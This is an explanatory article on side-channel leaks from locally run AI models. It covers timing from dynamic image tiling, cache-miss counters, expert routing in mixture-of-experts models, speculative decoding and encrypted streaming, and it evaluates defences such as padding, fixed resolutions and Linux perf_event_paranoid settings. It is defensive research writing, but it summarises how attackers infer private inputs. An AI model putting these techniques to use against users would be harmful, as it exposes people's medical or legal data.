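# Securing local AI systems against side-channel leakage from model inference

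## Local inference and what shared hardware reveals

Local inference means running a trained AI model on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop, phone, workstation or small embedded board, instead of sending requests to a company's data centre. Edge deployment is the broader term for running a model on or near the user's device. Compressed models and faster software have made this practical on ordinary hardware. People choose it for speed and offline use, but mostly for privacy, because they want help with medical records, confidential email or legal papers without a third party holding them.

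Nobody on the network can intercept a request that never leaves the laptop, and no provider can store it. The operating system adds another barrier by preventing programs from reading each other's memory. Neither barrier covers the hardware's behavior, such as how long the model takes to run, which parts of a cache it fills and how much power it draws. If any of these depends on the user's data, anyone who can measure it learns something about the data. Such a measurable by-product is called a side channel. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), lists timing, cache activity, memory traffic, power draw and electromagnetic emissions among the sources. It also points out that such attacks need no flaw in the software, which means that even a fully patched machine can leak data.

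The problem is older than language models. Some fast implementations of the AES cipher looked values up in precomputed tables, and the secret key influenced which entries the program read, so anyone who could work out which entries were read could recover the key. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites this as the precedent for its work on local language models. A language model also uses lookup tables, which are much larger, and the words it processes influence which entries it reads.

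### One request, from photograph to answer

A user might photograph a hospital letter and ask a model on her laptop what it means. This requires a vision-language model, which accepts pictures along with text. Her chat window is probably only a front end to a background server. According to *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), most local set-ups use such a server, which loads the model once, keeps it in memory and answers requests from other programs on the same machine.

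**Image preparation.** The software first turns the image into one or more fixed-size crops, called tiles. Older models shrank every image to the same square. Several newer ones use dynamic tiling, which chooses the number of tiles based on the image's shape. This preserves the proportions of a tall page, for example, but makes the amount of computation depend on that shape. A vision encoder (a neural network for images) turns the tiles into lists of numbers, which a projector converts into a form the language model can process.

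**Tokenization.** A tokenizer splits the typed question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. Most developers publish their tokenizers, so anyone who obtains the numbers can usually convert them back into text.

**Embedding lookup.** Next the software fetches each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Mathematically, this is the embedding table $W$ multiplied by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position and a 0 everywhere else. Because the zeros contribute nothing, programs skip the multiplication and read row $t$ of the table, $W[t]$, for token number $t$. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but it also means that which memory address the processor reads depends on the token.

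During **prefill**, the language model processes the whole prompt, picture and question together, largely in parallel. This produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software draws the first token of the answer from that distribution. The software also saves intermediate results in a "key-value cache" for use in later steps. This cache is a data structure in the program, not one of the processor caches described below.

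During decoding, which follows prefill, the model produces one token at a time. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes the end of each step for the small Meta model. The layers yield a final hidden state $h$ of 2,048 numbers. The program multiplies $h$ by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives 128,256 scores, and uses them to pick the next token. It then looks that token up in the embedding table to begin the next step, so the table handles the tokens of the answer as well as those of the question. Each step has to wait for the one before it, and Gao and colleagues observe that this reveals the order of the output tokens, whereas the parallel work of prefill scrambles the order of the input tokens.

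**Detokenization.** A second table turns each token number back into text. The server normally does this right after each step, so words appear on screen as the model produces them.

Tokenization and detokenization run on the CPU, the general-purpose processor. The model's layers, which do nearly all the arithmetic, usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) if the machine has a suitable one. Sources differ on the embedding lookup. Gao and colleagues say the mainstream local frameworks run it on the CPU by default, because reading a row takes little computation, while Weiss and colleagues say only some deployments do this. Anyone securing a particular machine will have to check where the lookup runs.

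llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine that many local products rely on, handles image encoding and projection in a component separate from the language model. It places that component on the GPU by default, but an option keeps it on the CPU. The llama.cpp server also lets users list the devices to offload work to, or specify "none", so the same model may be divided between the CPU and GPU quite differently on two machines. Even when a GPU is used, the CPU still handles image preprocessing, memory management and the decisions behind dynamic tiling, as Hadad and Guri (2026) note in *Shape and Substance*.

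On some machines, moving a step to the accelerator does not hide it from other programs. In Apple's M-series chips, the CPU and GPU use the same physical memory and share a system-level cache. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) explain in *SLAC* that data the GPU reads goes directly into that cache. Work on the GPU can therefore leave traces that a program on the CPU can detect.

### Caches, hits and misses

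Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. On a typical PC processor, each core (an independent processing unit) has its own first-level (L1) and second-level (L2) caches, and all cores usually share the last-level cache, which is the largest. Data moves between memory and caches in blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes long on common PC processors and 128 bytes on Apple's M1. An access to data already in a cache is called a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor must fetch the data from main memory, which takes roughly ten times as long.

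Suppose a cache hit takes about 10 nanoseconds and a miss about 100. The first time a program reads row 500 of a table, the read is a miss and takes 100 nanoseconds. When the program reads the same row again a moment later, the read is a hit and takes 10 nanoseconds. Both reads return the same data and differ only in how long they take.

When programs A and B share a cache, they compete for its limited space. The address of a piece of data determines which small group of slots, called a set, the data may occupy. If A's data fills a two-slot set and B reads something that belongs in the same set, the processor evicts one of A's lines to make space. When A next goes through its own data, one of the reads takes 100 nanoseconds instead of 10. This delay is evidence that B used an address in that set, even though A never read B's memory. If B is a language model and the address lies in a token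 table (a table indexed by token number, for embeddings or for detokenization), the delay is also a clue to the word being processed.

The cache set that a table lookup touches is only a vague clue to the token. An L1 cache on a PC commonly has 64 sets, so if the table's 128,256 entries are spread evenly over them, about 2,000 tokens share each set. But the words of an answer have to make sense together, so a long run of these clues narrows down a sentence far more than one clue narrows down a word.

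Sharing can also make a program faster. Operating systems often keep one copy in memory of a file or code library that several programs use. If B reads part of that copy, the processor caches it, and A's next read of the same part is faster, so A can infer that B used it. This signal is more precise than an eviction because it identifies a single cache line rather than any of the data that competes for a cache set. Measures against evictions may not prevent it, since it has a different cause.

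### Shared cores and performance counters

Two programs can often share an L1 cache, even though it belongs to a single core. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel sells as Hyper-Threading, one physical core runs two threads at once, and both use its L1 cache. SMT is meant to increase speed by letting one thread use circuits that the other leaves idle. Weiss and colleagues note that consumer machines commonly have SMT switched on by default and that an ordinary program can ask to run on a particular thread. A program running on the same core as the model can then time its own reads from the cache they share.

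Performance counters are another source of information. These processor registers count hardware events, such as cache misses, and engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Linux exposes them through an interface called perf_events. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security*, using that interface carries a "considerable risk of leaking sensitive data accessed by monitored processes". It can collect program names, memory locations, timestamps, event totals and, in some modes, the contents of registers and memory, as well as harmless facts such as the processor model and the amount of memory.

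The kernel's developers single out register and memory contents as potentially sensitive, understandably, because those can include the secret itself. For local models, less detailed measurements probably need to be treated as sensitive too. Hadad and Guri focus on totals such as the number of cache misses, which includes no addresses or data but can still vary with what a picture contains.

Attacks that use performance counters are easier to block than cache-timing attacks because the operating system can deny access to the counters. To time cache evictions, an attacker needs only a clock and some memory of their own.

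### Three observers

How much anyone can learn depends on their access, and the literature on local models supports a division into three observers.

The weakest attacker is a co-located process that can measure only elapsed time. This is another program running on the same machine without administrator rights, such as a desktop application or an editor plug-in with a hidden second purpose. The operating system keeps it out of the model's memory, but it can still read processor usage statistics and work out when a request started and ended. If the model uses dynamic tiling, the process may infer the shape of an image from the request's duration. Longer answers also take more time, because decoding takes one step per token.

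A co-located process may obtain much more information if it can also read performance counters or detect cache contention. Counter totals may indicate the kind of content, such as a dense medical image or a sparse page of text, and cache timing around the token tables may expose the text itself. Each method depends on different conditions, and a defender can often remove one of them with little effort. Reading counters depends on system settings, L1 cache contention requires running on the same core, and the quick-read signal requires a shared copy in memory. Some attacks also need calibration, which is easy when a local server accepts prompts from any program on the machine, because the process can submit known text and record the traces.

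The same signals may reveal the model's design, including the number and type of its layers, or even its parameters. The design of a freely downloadable model is already public, so the main concern is the user's data. A company that ships a proprietary model inside a product also has reason to protect the model itself. So does a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records, since Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a model can retain portions of its training data.

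The third observer is a person close enough to measure the device, who needs no software on it. As a processor's circuits switch on and off, they change the current it draws and the electromagnetic field around it. These changes depend on the operations and, to some extent, on the values being processed, so a probe near the chip may pick up enough to recover text. Alhalawani and colleagues assume an observer who only takes measurements but has practised beforehand on a reference device. Cameras, drones and sensors are easier targets than a laptop in a locked office, because they often sit where strangers can reach them and have little protection against tampering.

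Two other adversaries fall outside this scheme. An administrator of an ordinary computer can read the model's memory directly and does not need side channels. An attacker who disturbs the clock or supply voltage to force errors is interfering with the machine, not just measuring it, and this requires different defences.

No single measure deals with every signal and every observer, so it makes sense to assess each one by which signals it removes, which observers it stops, and how much speed, memory, accuracy or convenience it sacrifices. Disconnecting the laptop from the network, for example, removes none of the signals, because the model runs for just as long and reads the same memory as before. A co-located process can still record them, though it has to wait for a connection before it can send anything out, and a person with a probe is unaffected. The user loses updates and online tools.

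## Making every input cost the same amount of work

An attacker who can measure only elapsed time learns nothing about the input if the model always takes equally long. Some defences therefore aim to make the model do the same amount of work for every input. Images are the easiest place to start, because in many vision-language models the work depends mostly on how many tiles the image is split into, and that number is small.

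### From an image's shape to its tile count

LLaVA v1.5, an older open vision-language model, turns every image into a square of 336 by 336 pixels. Its successor LLaVA-NeXT, also known as LLaVA v1.6, uses dynamic tiling. The software picks the grid of m × n tiles that distorts the image's proportions least and cuts the image to fit. It then adds one shrunken copy of the whole picture, since a model that received only the crops could lose track of how they fit together. The total is

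$$N = m \times n + 1.$$

A tall phone photograph typically gets a 1 × 2 grid, which produces three tiles (two crops and an overview). A square image gets a 2 × 2 grid, which produces five (four crops and an overview). Extra tiles slow down the vision encoder, and they also slow down the language model's prefill because they lengthen the prompt.

The tile count depends on the image's shape, not its content. A blank square and a square X-ray both get five tiles. An observer who works out the count must still guess what kind of picture has those proportions, and may guess wrong. For example, an A4 page is 1.41 times as tall as it is wide, exactly midway, as a ratio, between a square and a 1:2 image, so small details of a model's selection rule will decide which grid the page gets.

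### How large the timing difference is

Hadad and Guri timed LLaVA v1.6 on two desktop machines, one with an Intel Core i7-13700 and one with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X. Both ran llama.cpp with compressed weights under Ubuntu 24.04. The researchers pinned the model to one processor core to reduce scheduling noise, which may partly explain why a single picture took so long. They generated 250 synthetic images per category, with exact proportions of 1:1 or 1:2.

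| Machine | Portrait, 3 tiles | Square, 5 tiles | Ratio | Time per tile, portrait and square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 49 s | 111 s | 2.27 | 16.3 s and 22.2 s |
| AMD | 18 s | 29 s | 1.61 | 6.0 s and 5.8 s |

On the Intel machine, the times for the two shapes never overlapped, so a single threshold sorted every image correctly. Flushing the system's caches before each run did not change this. The times come from the inference engine's log of prompt evaluation, which an outside program cannot read. But prompt evaluation took more than 95% of the running time, so a program that monitors processor usage would measure almost the same gap. That share would be smaller for a user who asks for long answers, and total running time would then be a less reliable indicator of the image's shape.

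Content barely affected the time. Square images of random noise, documents, landscapes and X-rays averaged between 107.4 and 110.5 seconds, a spread of less than 3%. (Their cache-miss counts did differ, which is a separate leak with separate remedies.)

Two comparisons suggest that tiling causes the timing differences. LLaVA v1.5, which uses a fixed square input, took nearly the same time for images of every shape. Qwen2-VL, an independently developed model that also adapts to the image's shape, took about 60% longer for squares than for rectangles.

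### Why the Intel gap is wider than the tile count predicts

If every tile took the same time, five tiles would take 5/3, or 1.67, times as long as three. The ratio on the AMD machine was 1.61, which is close to that, and 5.5 seconds per tile plus a fixed 1.5 seconds fits both AMD times exactly. The same calculation for the Intel machine gives 31 seconds per tile and a fixed time of minus 44 seconds, which is impossible. On that machine, each tile of a square image must have taken longer than each tile of a portrait one.

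Attention could explain the excess, but the AMD machine ran the same model in the same software and showed no such excess. In attention, a model compares every part of its input with every other part, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. If attention were all the work, the ratio would be 25/9, or 2.78, so a mixture of attention and ordinary work could give 2.27.

Last-level cache size is another possible explanation, but a weaker one than the totals of 30 MB for Intel and 64 MB for AMD suggest. Data for five tiles might overflow the Intel cache and still fit in AMD's total, but the AMD chip splits its cache into two 32 MB halves, each serving eight cores, and a process pinned to one core mainly uses its own half.

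Power management seems a more plausible explanation, since a processor that runs flat out for two minutes may reach a heat or power limit and slow down, which would penalise the longer job. But Qwen2-VL's gap was only 60%, apparently on the same Intel machine. Hadad and Guri leave varying the power settings and simultaneous multithreading to future work. A defender therefore can't reliably estimate from tile counts how much time padding will add, and has to time the actual model on the actual machine.

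### Padding every image to the largest grid

Constant-work padding removes this difference by giving every image as many tiles as the largest permitted grid. In the case above, a portrait image with three tiles would get two filler tiles, for a total of five. The vision encoder and the language model's prefill must process the filler tiles just as they do real ones, but the filler must not affect the answer.

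Delaying the answer hides the processing time only from someone who can see nothing except when the answer arrives. If a program processed a portrait image in 49 seconds and then sat idle for another 62 before showing the result, a co-located process monitoring processor usage could detect that the work stopped after 49 seconds. To hide the difference from that process, the processor has to do extra work, which also drains a laptop's battery.

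Hadad and Guri estimated that padding would increase the time for portrait images on the Intel machine by about 126%, from 49 to 111 seconds. They calculated this from the unpadded timings and did not build and time a padded version. The AMD figures imply a 61% increase.

The average cost depends on what people send. Suppose 70% of a user's images are portrait and 30% are square. Without padding, the time reveals the shape, and the average information in that shape is

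$$H = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. The mean time is 0.7 × 49 + 0.3 × 111 = 67.6 seconds. With padding, the time carries no information about the shape and every image takes 111 seconds, so the mean rises by 64%. Square images take no longer than before, and the portrait ones bear the whole increase. On the AMD machine the mean would go from 21.3 to 29 seconds, or 36% more.

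Padding doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the model ignores the filler. But every input then needs enough memory for the largest grid, which may be a problem on a phone.

### A fixed resolution

Hadad and Guri also propose a "privacy mode", a setting in llama.cpp or PyTorch that would turn off dynamic tiling and shrink every image to one square, as LLaVA v1.5 does. This saves time because every image gets the smallest amount of work instead of the largest. LLaVA v1.5's flat timings are good evidence that this approach closes the leak from tile counts. Large photographs still take slightly longer to open and shrink than small ones, but the difference is a tiny part of the total time.

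Shrinking images loses detail, and Hadad and Guri did not measure how much this reduces accuracy. An A4 page is 11.7 inches tall, so shrinking it to 336 pixels high leaves about 29 pixels per inch. A line of 10-point type is then 4 pixels high, with most lower-case letters about half that, and no model can reliably read text that small. A 2 × 2 grid doubles the resolution to 57 pixels per inch and the line to 8 pixels, which is still poor but may be enough for large or clean print. Shrinking does much less harm to a photograph of a rash or a broken pipe.

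A fair test of tiling would run one model with tiling on and off, using the kind of documents its users have. Comparing benchmark scores for LLaVA v1.5 and LLaVA v1.6 would not isolate the effect of tiling, because the two models differ in other ways too.

A developer could choose a fixed size larger than the smallest one, such as three tiles for every image. On the Intel machine, every image would then take about 49 seconds, which is less than the current average, but square images would lose detail.

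### A few size classes

Some models allow far more grids than the two above, which makes padding every image to the largest one very wasteful. A compromise is to round each image up to one of a few sizes. If an observer can distinguish k size classes, each image reveals at most log₂ k bits on average, because the entropy of k outcomes reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all are equally likely.

A hypothetical model allows 1 to 12 crops plus the overview. In this example, all twelve counts are equally common and processing time is proportional to the number of tiles.

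| Size classes | Tile counts after padding | Average information | Mean tiles | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no padding) | 2 to 13 | 3.58 bits | 7.5 | none |
| 4 | 4, 7, 10 or 13 | 2 bits | 8.5 | 13% |
| 3 | 5, 9 or 13 | 1.58 bits | 9 | 20% |
| 2 | 7 or 13 | 1 bit | 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 13 | 0 bits | 13 | 73% |

Reducing the number of classes from twelve to two removes more than 2.5 bits of leakage and increases the work by a third. Removing the last bit, by going from two classes to one, adds more work than all the earlier reductions combined.

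The bound is easy to over-trust because it is an average, and a rare class reveals more than the average when it occurs. In the 70/30 example, a portrait image reveals 0.51 bits and a square one 1.74. If only 1% of images fell into some class, each would reveal 6.6 bits. The information also adds up, so ten pages from one file can reveal up to ten times as much as one page. The number of bits also does not measure harm, since one bit is enough to tell an observer that a patient had an X-ray if X-rays are the clinic's only square images.

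Some accelerators already impose size classes. Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small boards, runs only models whose array sizes were fixed at compile time, and many phone accelerators either require fixed sizes or work best with them. Developers either pad inputs to one size or compile a separate version for each of several sizes. Fixed sizes happen to help privacy, but only within a single run of the compiled program. If that program encodes one tile at a time, the software still runs it three times for a portrait image and five times for a square one. The number of runs must also be constant, as must any work that the accelerator cannot handle and passes back to the CPU.

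### When the extra work disappears

Inference software can undo padding, because its developers have spent years removing useless computation. Many programs mark filler positions so that the model ignores them, and a well-optimised attention routine may skip those positions altogether. The output is still correct, but the portrait image again takes less time to process. A software update could introduce this skipping without anyone noticing. The only safe check is to time padded inputs of every shape, and to repeat the test after each update.

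Even perfect input padding doesn't hide the length of the answer, which still affects the total response time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed in *Time Will Tell* that the number of output tokens can expose private facts about the input. They inferred the target language in translation tasks and the assigned category in classification tasks. A classifier that answers "benign" or "malignant, refer urgently" has the same problem, because the second answer takes longer to generate.

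The remedy is again padding. After the answer ends, the model keeps generating hidden tokens until the output reaches a fixed length or a size class. If answers average 100 tokens and the fixed length is 500, decoding takes five times the work. The user can read the real answer as it appears, so the padding mainly delays the next request. For classification, a fix that takes less computation is to have the model output a one-token code for each category and let ordinary software translate it.

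### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation, and several popular open models use the design. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses six for each token.

The total work here is already constant, since N tokens cause 6N expert runs per layer whatever the text is about. The leak comes from how those runs are distributed among the experts. During prefill, the number of tokens each expert receives reflects the subject of the whole prompt, while during decoding, the set of experts that run reflects the individual token.

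In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this reveals, using synthetic health records that mentioned one of 116 illnesses. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time. A classifier using expert loads recorded directly from the software identified the illness in 56.5% of short free-text prompts and 99.9% of short prompts that followed a known template. It reached 95.4% when trained on some templates and tested on another. Hardware measurements on a CPU worked almost as well as direct recording, with 99.8% accuracy on the templated prompts. Hardware measurements also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU.

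These laboratory results depend on strong conditions. The CPU attacks need a process on the same core as the model, sharing the same model library, and the main GPU attack needs access to performance counters. The attacker must also profile the model beforehand. Other users of the same model add noise. With four competing workloads, the CPU method correctly identified 81.8% of experts during decoding, down from 99.2%. Leakage also depends on the model's design. TinyMixtral, with only four experts per layer, exposed the illness in 9.5% of short free-text prompts.

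The bound from size classes helps explain why expert choices reveal so much. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers for each token. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 from 32, so one layer can carry at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and all 24 layers about 363. Their measurements lowered this ceiling to 206 bits, because some choices are much more common than others and the layers carry overlapping information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. Their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the full list of expert choices. They assumed that the attacker already had a complete and accurate list, so this result estimates what the choices contain, not what a program on a laptop could collect.

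Running every expert for every token would remove the leak, but it would take more than ten times the expert computation for DeepSeek-V2 Lite and eight times for gpt-oss-20b, and models use experts to avoid that computation. Padding each expert's share of the tokens with filler takes less computation. Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, measured the effect of padding in a different setting, a genome model that sends encrypted work to remote servers. Using the unpadded counts, a classifier correctly identified which of 16 groups of organisms a DNA sequence came from in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding every expert to match the busiest one in its layer cut this to 8.9% and increased the number of slots sent to the servers to 1.38 times the unpadded number. Padding that did not depend on the input removed the leak and increased the number of slots to 2.71 times the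 unpadded number.

When Yang and Liu used smaller size classes, rounding the counts to multiples of 16 instead of 256, the padded system sent less data than the original unpadded one, but accuracy rose back to 25%.

The overhead Ding and colleagues report for padding every expert to match the busiest one probably applies only to prefill, when hundreds of tokens spread over all the experts and the busiest is not far above the average. During decoding, the model processes one token at a time, so the selected experts have one token each and the rest have none. Padding then means running every expert. Ding and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to the router and shuffling the order of experts, but they did not test these defences, and noise in the router may make the answers worse. A dense model avoids this leak today because every token passes through the same weights, but it is slower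 than a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size.

### Early exit and speculative decoding

Some models use early exit to save time on easy inputs. They compute a confidence score after a few layers and skip the remaining layers if the score is high enough. Running time then depends on how easy the input was. Equalising the time may not be enough, as *GATEBLEED* (2025) demonstrated with a small image classifier whose short and full paths took essentially the same time. The processor had a built-in unit for matrix arithmetic that powers down when idle and takes a moment to power up again. Whether the unit was on or off showed which path the model had taken, almost without error over 20,000 trials. Two paths that take the same time can still use different parts of the chip, so the dependable fix is to disable early exit and run every layer, which gives up all the time early exit would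 have saved.

Speculative decoding is more common in language models. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses in one pass and keeps those it agrees with. Predictable text advances several tokens per pass and surprising text only one, so the pace of the output varies with the words. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports using this variation to identify which of 50 known queries a user had sent, with accuracy from 91.6% to about 100% depending on the speculation method. Picking from 50 known queries is much easier than recovering an arbitrary one. On a private machine, the fix is to switch speculation off for sensitive work and accept slower output.

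### Answers that travel over a network

A clinic or household may keep its model on one edge server and connect to it from laptops and phones. The data then stays in the building but crosses the local network. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. If the server streams its answer token by token, anyone who can watch the traffic can see the size and arrival time of each packet.

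In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted answers from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and would be around 50% for guessing on their data. The score was above 98% for 17 of the models.

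McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which had proved easy to attack and hard to protect. Adding text of random length to each packet lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the three gave complete protection, though batches of five or more worked well for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from present attack techniques. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding.

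Random padding still leaks information because it only adds noise to the packet sizes, and a classifier can average out that noise over the hundreds of packets in an answer. Making all packets the same size removes this information. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* found that doing so reduced the accuracy of its attack by 98% but made each packet's payload 230 times larger.

Sending 230 times as much data is a serious expense for a company with millions of users, but a negligible one for a clinic. A token averages about 4.5 characters, so 230 times as much is roughly a kilobyte. At 20 tokens a second, the stream needs about 20 kilobytes a second, a small fraction of what a video call uses. A private server can therefore use the strong version of this defence, which large providers have reason to weaken.

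Padding packets to equal sizes doesn't hide their timing. Carlini and Nasr (2024) report in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that their attack kept working after services had fixed the packet-length leak. The server can hide the timing by sending one packet at regular intervals, say every 50 milliseconds, and using filler when no token is ready. The interval has to be long enough for the model to keep up, and the stream has to continue to a standard length so that its duration doesn't reveal the length of the answer. A simpler option is to send the whole answer as one padded message at a fixed time after the request, but then the user can't start reading until the full answer arrives.

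## Restricting access to performance counters and other measurements

Padding equalises the amount of work a model does, but pictures of the same shape can still cause different numbers of cache misses, which the processor's performance counters record. Linux can block access to these counters without any change to the model, because programs must request them through the kernel, which can deny the request. Denying access doesn't slow the model, increase its memory use or reduce its accuracy, but it does inconvenience people who profile software.

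### How Linux decides who may count

Linux programs request access to performance counters through the `perf_event_open` system call. Whether the kernel grants access depends first on a machine-wide setting, `perf_event_paranoid`. Higher values are more restrictive. The Linux kernel documentation defines levels from −1 to 2, and Debian and Ubuntu have each added a stricter one.

| Level | What a program without special privileges may measure |
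|---|---|
| −1 | Almost everything, on the whole machine |
| 0 | The whole machine or single programs, without the rawest kernel traces |
| 1 | Single programs only |
| 2 | Single programs, and only while they run their own code, not the kernel's |
| 3 (Debian's addition) | Nothing |
| 4 (Ubuntu's addition) | Nothing |

Raising `perf_event_paranoid` from 1 to 2 does little to protect a local model, because the change stops unprivileged users from profiling the kernel, while the model's arithmetic runs almost entirely in ordinary program code. Lutomirski made 2 the default in *perf/core*, arguing that kernel profiling let any user follow the kernel's control flow and dump its registers.

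To count events in another program, a process must also pass the permission check used for ptrace, the debugging interface. Roughly, the kernel requires that both programs run under the same user account and that the target has not disabled such access. Hadad and Guri assume a hostile program running under the victim's own account, so their attacker passes the check. Running the model under a separate account makes the check fail at levels 1 and 2, but at level 0 or below the attacker can count events across the whole machine, including those from other accounts' programs.

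Ubuntu enables a security module called Yama, which stops programs under one account from attaching debuggers to each other. Yama doesn't protect the counters, because they need only the weaker permission to read. (Where nothing like Yama is active, a program under the same account can usually read the model's memory directly, so an attacker doesn't need the counters.) An inference server could block all unprivileged programs from reading its counters by marking itself off limits with a single system call, as some programs that hold passwords do. It would then lose crash dumps and be harder to debug. This looks like an easy addition for software that handles medical or legal papers, though it does nothing against machine-wide counting at level 0.

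A process with the CAP_PERFMON privilege is exempt from all of these restrictions. Linux divides the administrator's power into separate privileges called capabilities, and CAP_PERFMON covers little besides performance monitoring. Before it was introduced in 2020, the usual exemption was CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also permits many unrelated actions, such as mounting file systems. The kernel still accepts CAP_SYS_ADMIN for compatibility, but its developers discourage using it for this purpose. Since kernel version 5.9, a process with CAP_PERFMON also skips the ptrace check, so it can observe every program on the machine, including the model.

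### What Debian, Ubuntu and Android set by default

Hadad and Guri recommend level 3, which is right for Debian but needs care elsewhere. They also state that level 2 or lower is the default "commonly used in standard Linux distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian", which is wrong for both distributions.

Debian has been stricter than the standard kernel for over a decade. Its kernel carries a patch by Hutchings, *security perf allow further restriction of perf event open.patch*, that adds level 3 and a build option to make it the default. He wrote in a message to the kernel mailing list (LKML, 2016) that Debian had adopted the stricter default the previous August. Ubuntu followed in version 16.10, after Cook requested it in *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3*. Ubuntu has since moved to its own level, which Pellizzer (2025) describes as "Ubuntu-specific" in *CAP_PERFMON insufficient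 to get perf data*. The example machine in Arm's *Get ready for performance analysis with Sysreport* prints the value 4, which is presumably Ubuntu's default, since no standard kernel has a level 4.

On a Debian or Ubuntu machine with default settings, the counter-based half of Hadad and Guri's attack should fail at the first step. They argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that people who run local models are often developers who have lowered the setting that restricts access to the counters so they can profile their code. They offer no survey of how common this is, but it is plausible.

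An administrator who sets the value to 3 may not get the intended protection. The standard kernel has no rule above level 2, so on a distribution without Debian's patch, 3 does the same as 2. On Ubuntu, according to Pellizzer, the blanket refusal applies at level 4, so changing 4 to 3 might even weaken the machine. Cascardo's *perf_event_open is not restricted to admin by default* gives a test that is safer than relying on the number. If the restriction works, `perf stat true` fails when run as an ordinary user.

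That test comes from a 2020 case in which Cascardo found that Ubuntu's 18.04 kernel for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, lacked the build option, so any user could read the counters. Ubuntu has released a fix. Lin (2018), in *enable CONFIG_SECURITY_PERF_EVENTS_RESTRICT*, had already submitted the same correction for Ubuntu's kernel for virtual machines because Ubuntu's own security tests required it. The Raspberry Pi case matters for edge deployment because both kernels were specialised, with their own configuration files, and a small AI board from a hardware vendor typically runs a kernel of that kind.

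Android's default is less clear. Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, wrote in *security,perf* (2016) that Android had merged the patch and required it, and a patch posting archived by Openwall (2016) gives 3 as the default on both Debian and Android. But a phone kernel published by e Foundation, which develops a version of Android, contains a change that deletes level 3 from the kernel's documentation. Apps may still be unable to read the counters, because newer kernels let SELinux, the access-control system Android relies on, refuse `perf_event_open` at any level. The level therefore has to be read together with the SELinux policy, and trying to open a counter from an ordinary app is again the more reliable check.

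### What the cache-miss counts showed

Hadad and Guri tested whether counters reveal more than an image's shape by comparing images of 672 by 672 pixels, all of which LLaVA v1.6 cuts into five tiles. The last column below shows their miss counts divided by their times.

| Content | Cache misses | Time | Misses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.9 billion | 107.4 s | 157 million |
| Document | 17.6 billion | 107.6 s | 164 million |
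| Landscape | 17.8 billion | 109.0 s | 163 million |
| X-ray | 17.9 billion | 110.5 s | 162 million |

The highest miss count is 6% above the lowest. Hadad and Guri interpret this as a difference between dense images, such as X-rays, and sparse ones, such as pages of text. Their figures don't support the grouping in their appendix, which puts documents with noise as images that cause few misses. Documents cause 0.3 billion fewer misses than X-rays and 0.7 billion more than noise, and they cause slightly more misses per second of running time than X-rays do. Most of the gap is between noise and the other kinds of image, and users rarely ask a model about images of noise.

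On the AMD machine, noise and X-rays each caused 4.6 billion cache misses. Rounding to one decimal place could hide a difference of about 2%, but not one of 6%. Hadad and Guri attribute this to AMD's larger last-level cache, but a process pinned to one core mainly uses 32 MB of it, barely more than Intel's 30 MB. Processor families also differ in which events they count as cache misses, so the two machines may not have measured the same thing. This result alone doesn't justify buying a processor with a larger cache.

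Hadad and Guri then combined time and misses in a classifier, a decision tree at most three questions deep, and tested it on four synthetic classes:

| Class | Shape | Share correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Portrait | 73% |
| Chest X-ray | Portrait | 93% |
| Encrypted data (noise) | Square | 100% |
| Technical schematic | Square | 67% |

Overall accuracy was 84%. Comparing this with the 25% expected from guessing among four classes overstates the result, because the experimenters assigned a shape to each class and timing reveals the shape without error. An observer with no access to counters would therefore already get about half right. The counters added the rest by distinguishing between the two classes of each shape with roughly 83% accuracy. In a real clinic, documents and X-rays come in several shapes, and scanned reports contain photographs, stamps and handwriting.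 The published rates are consistent with 42 right answers on a test set of only 50 images, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, although a larger set could produce the same percentages.

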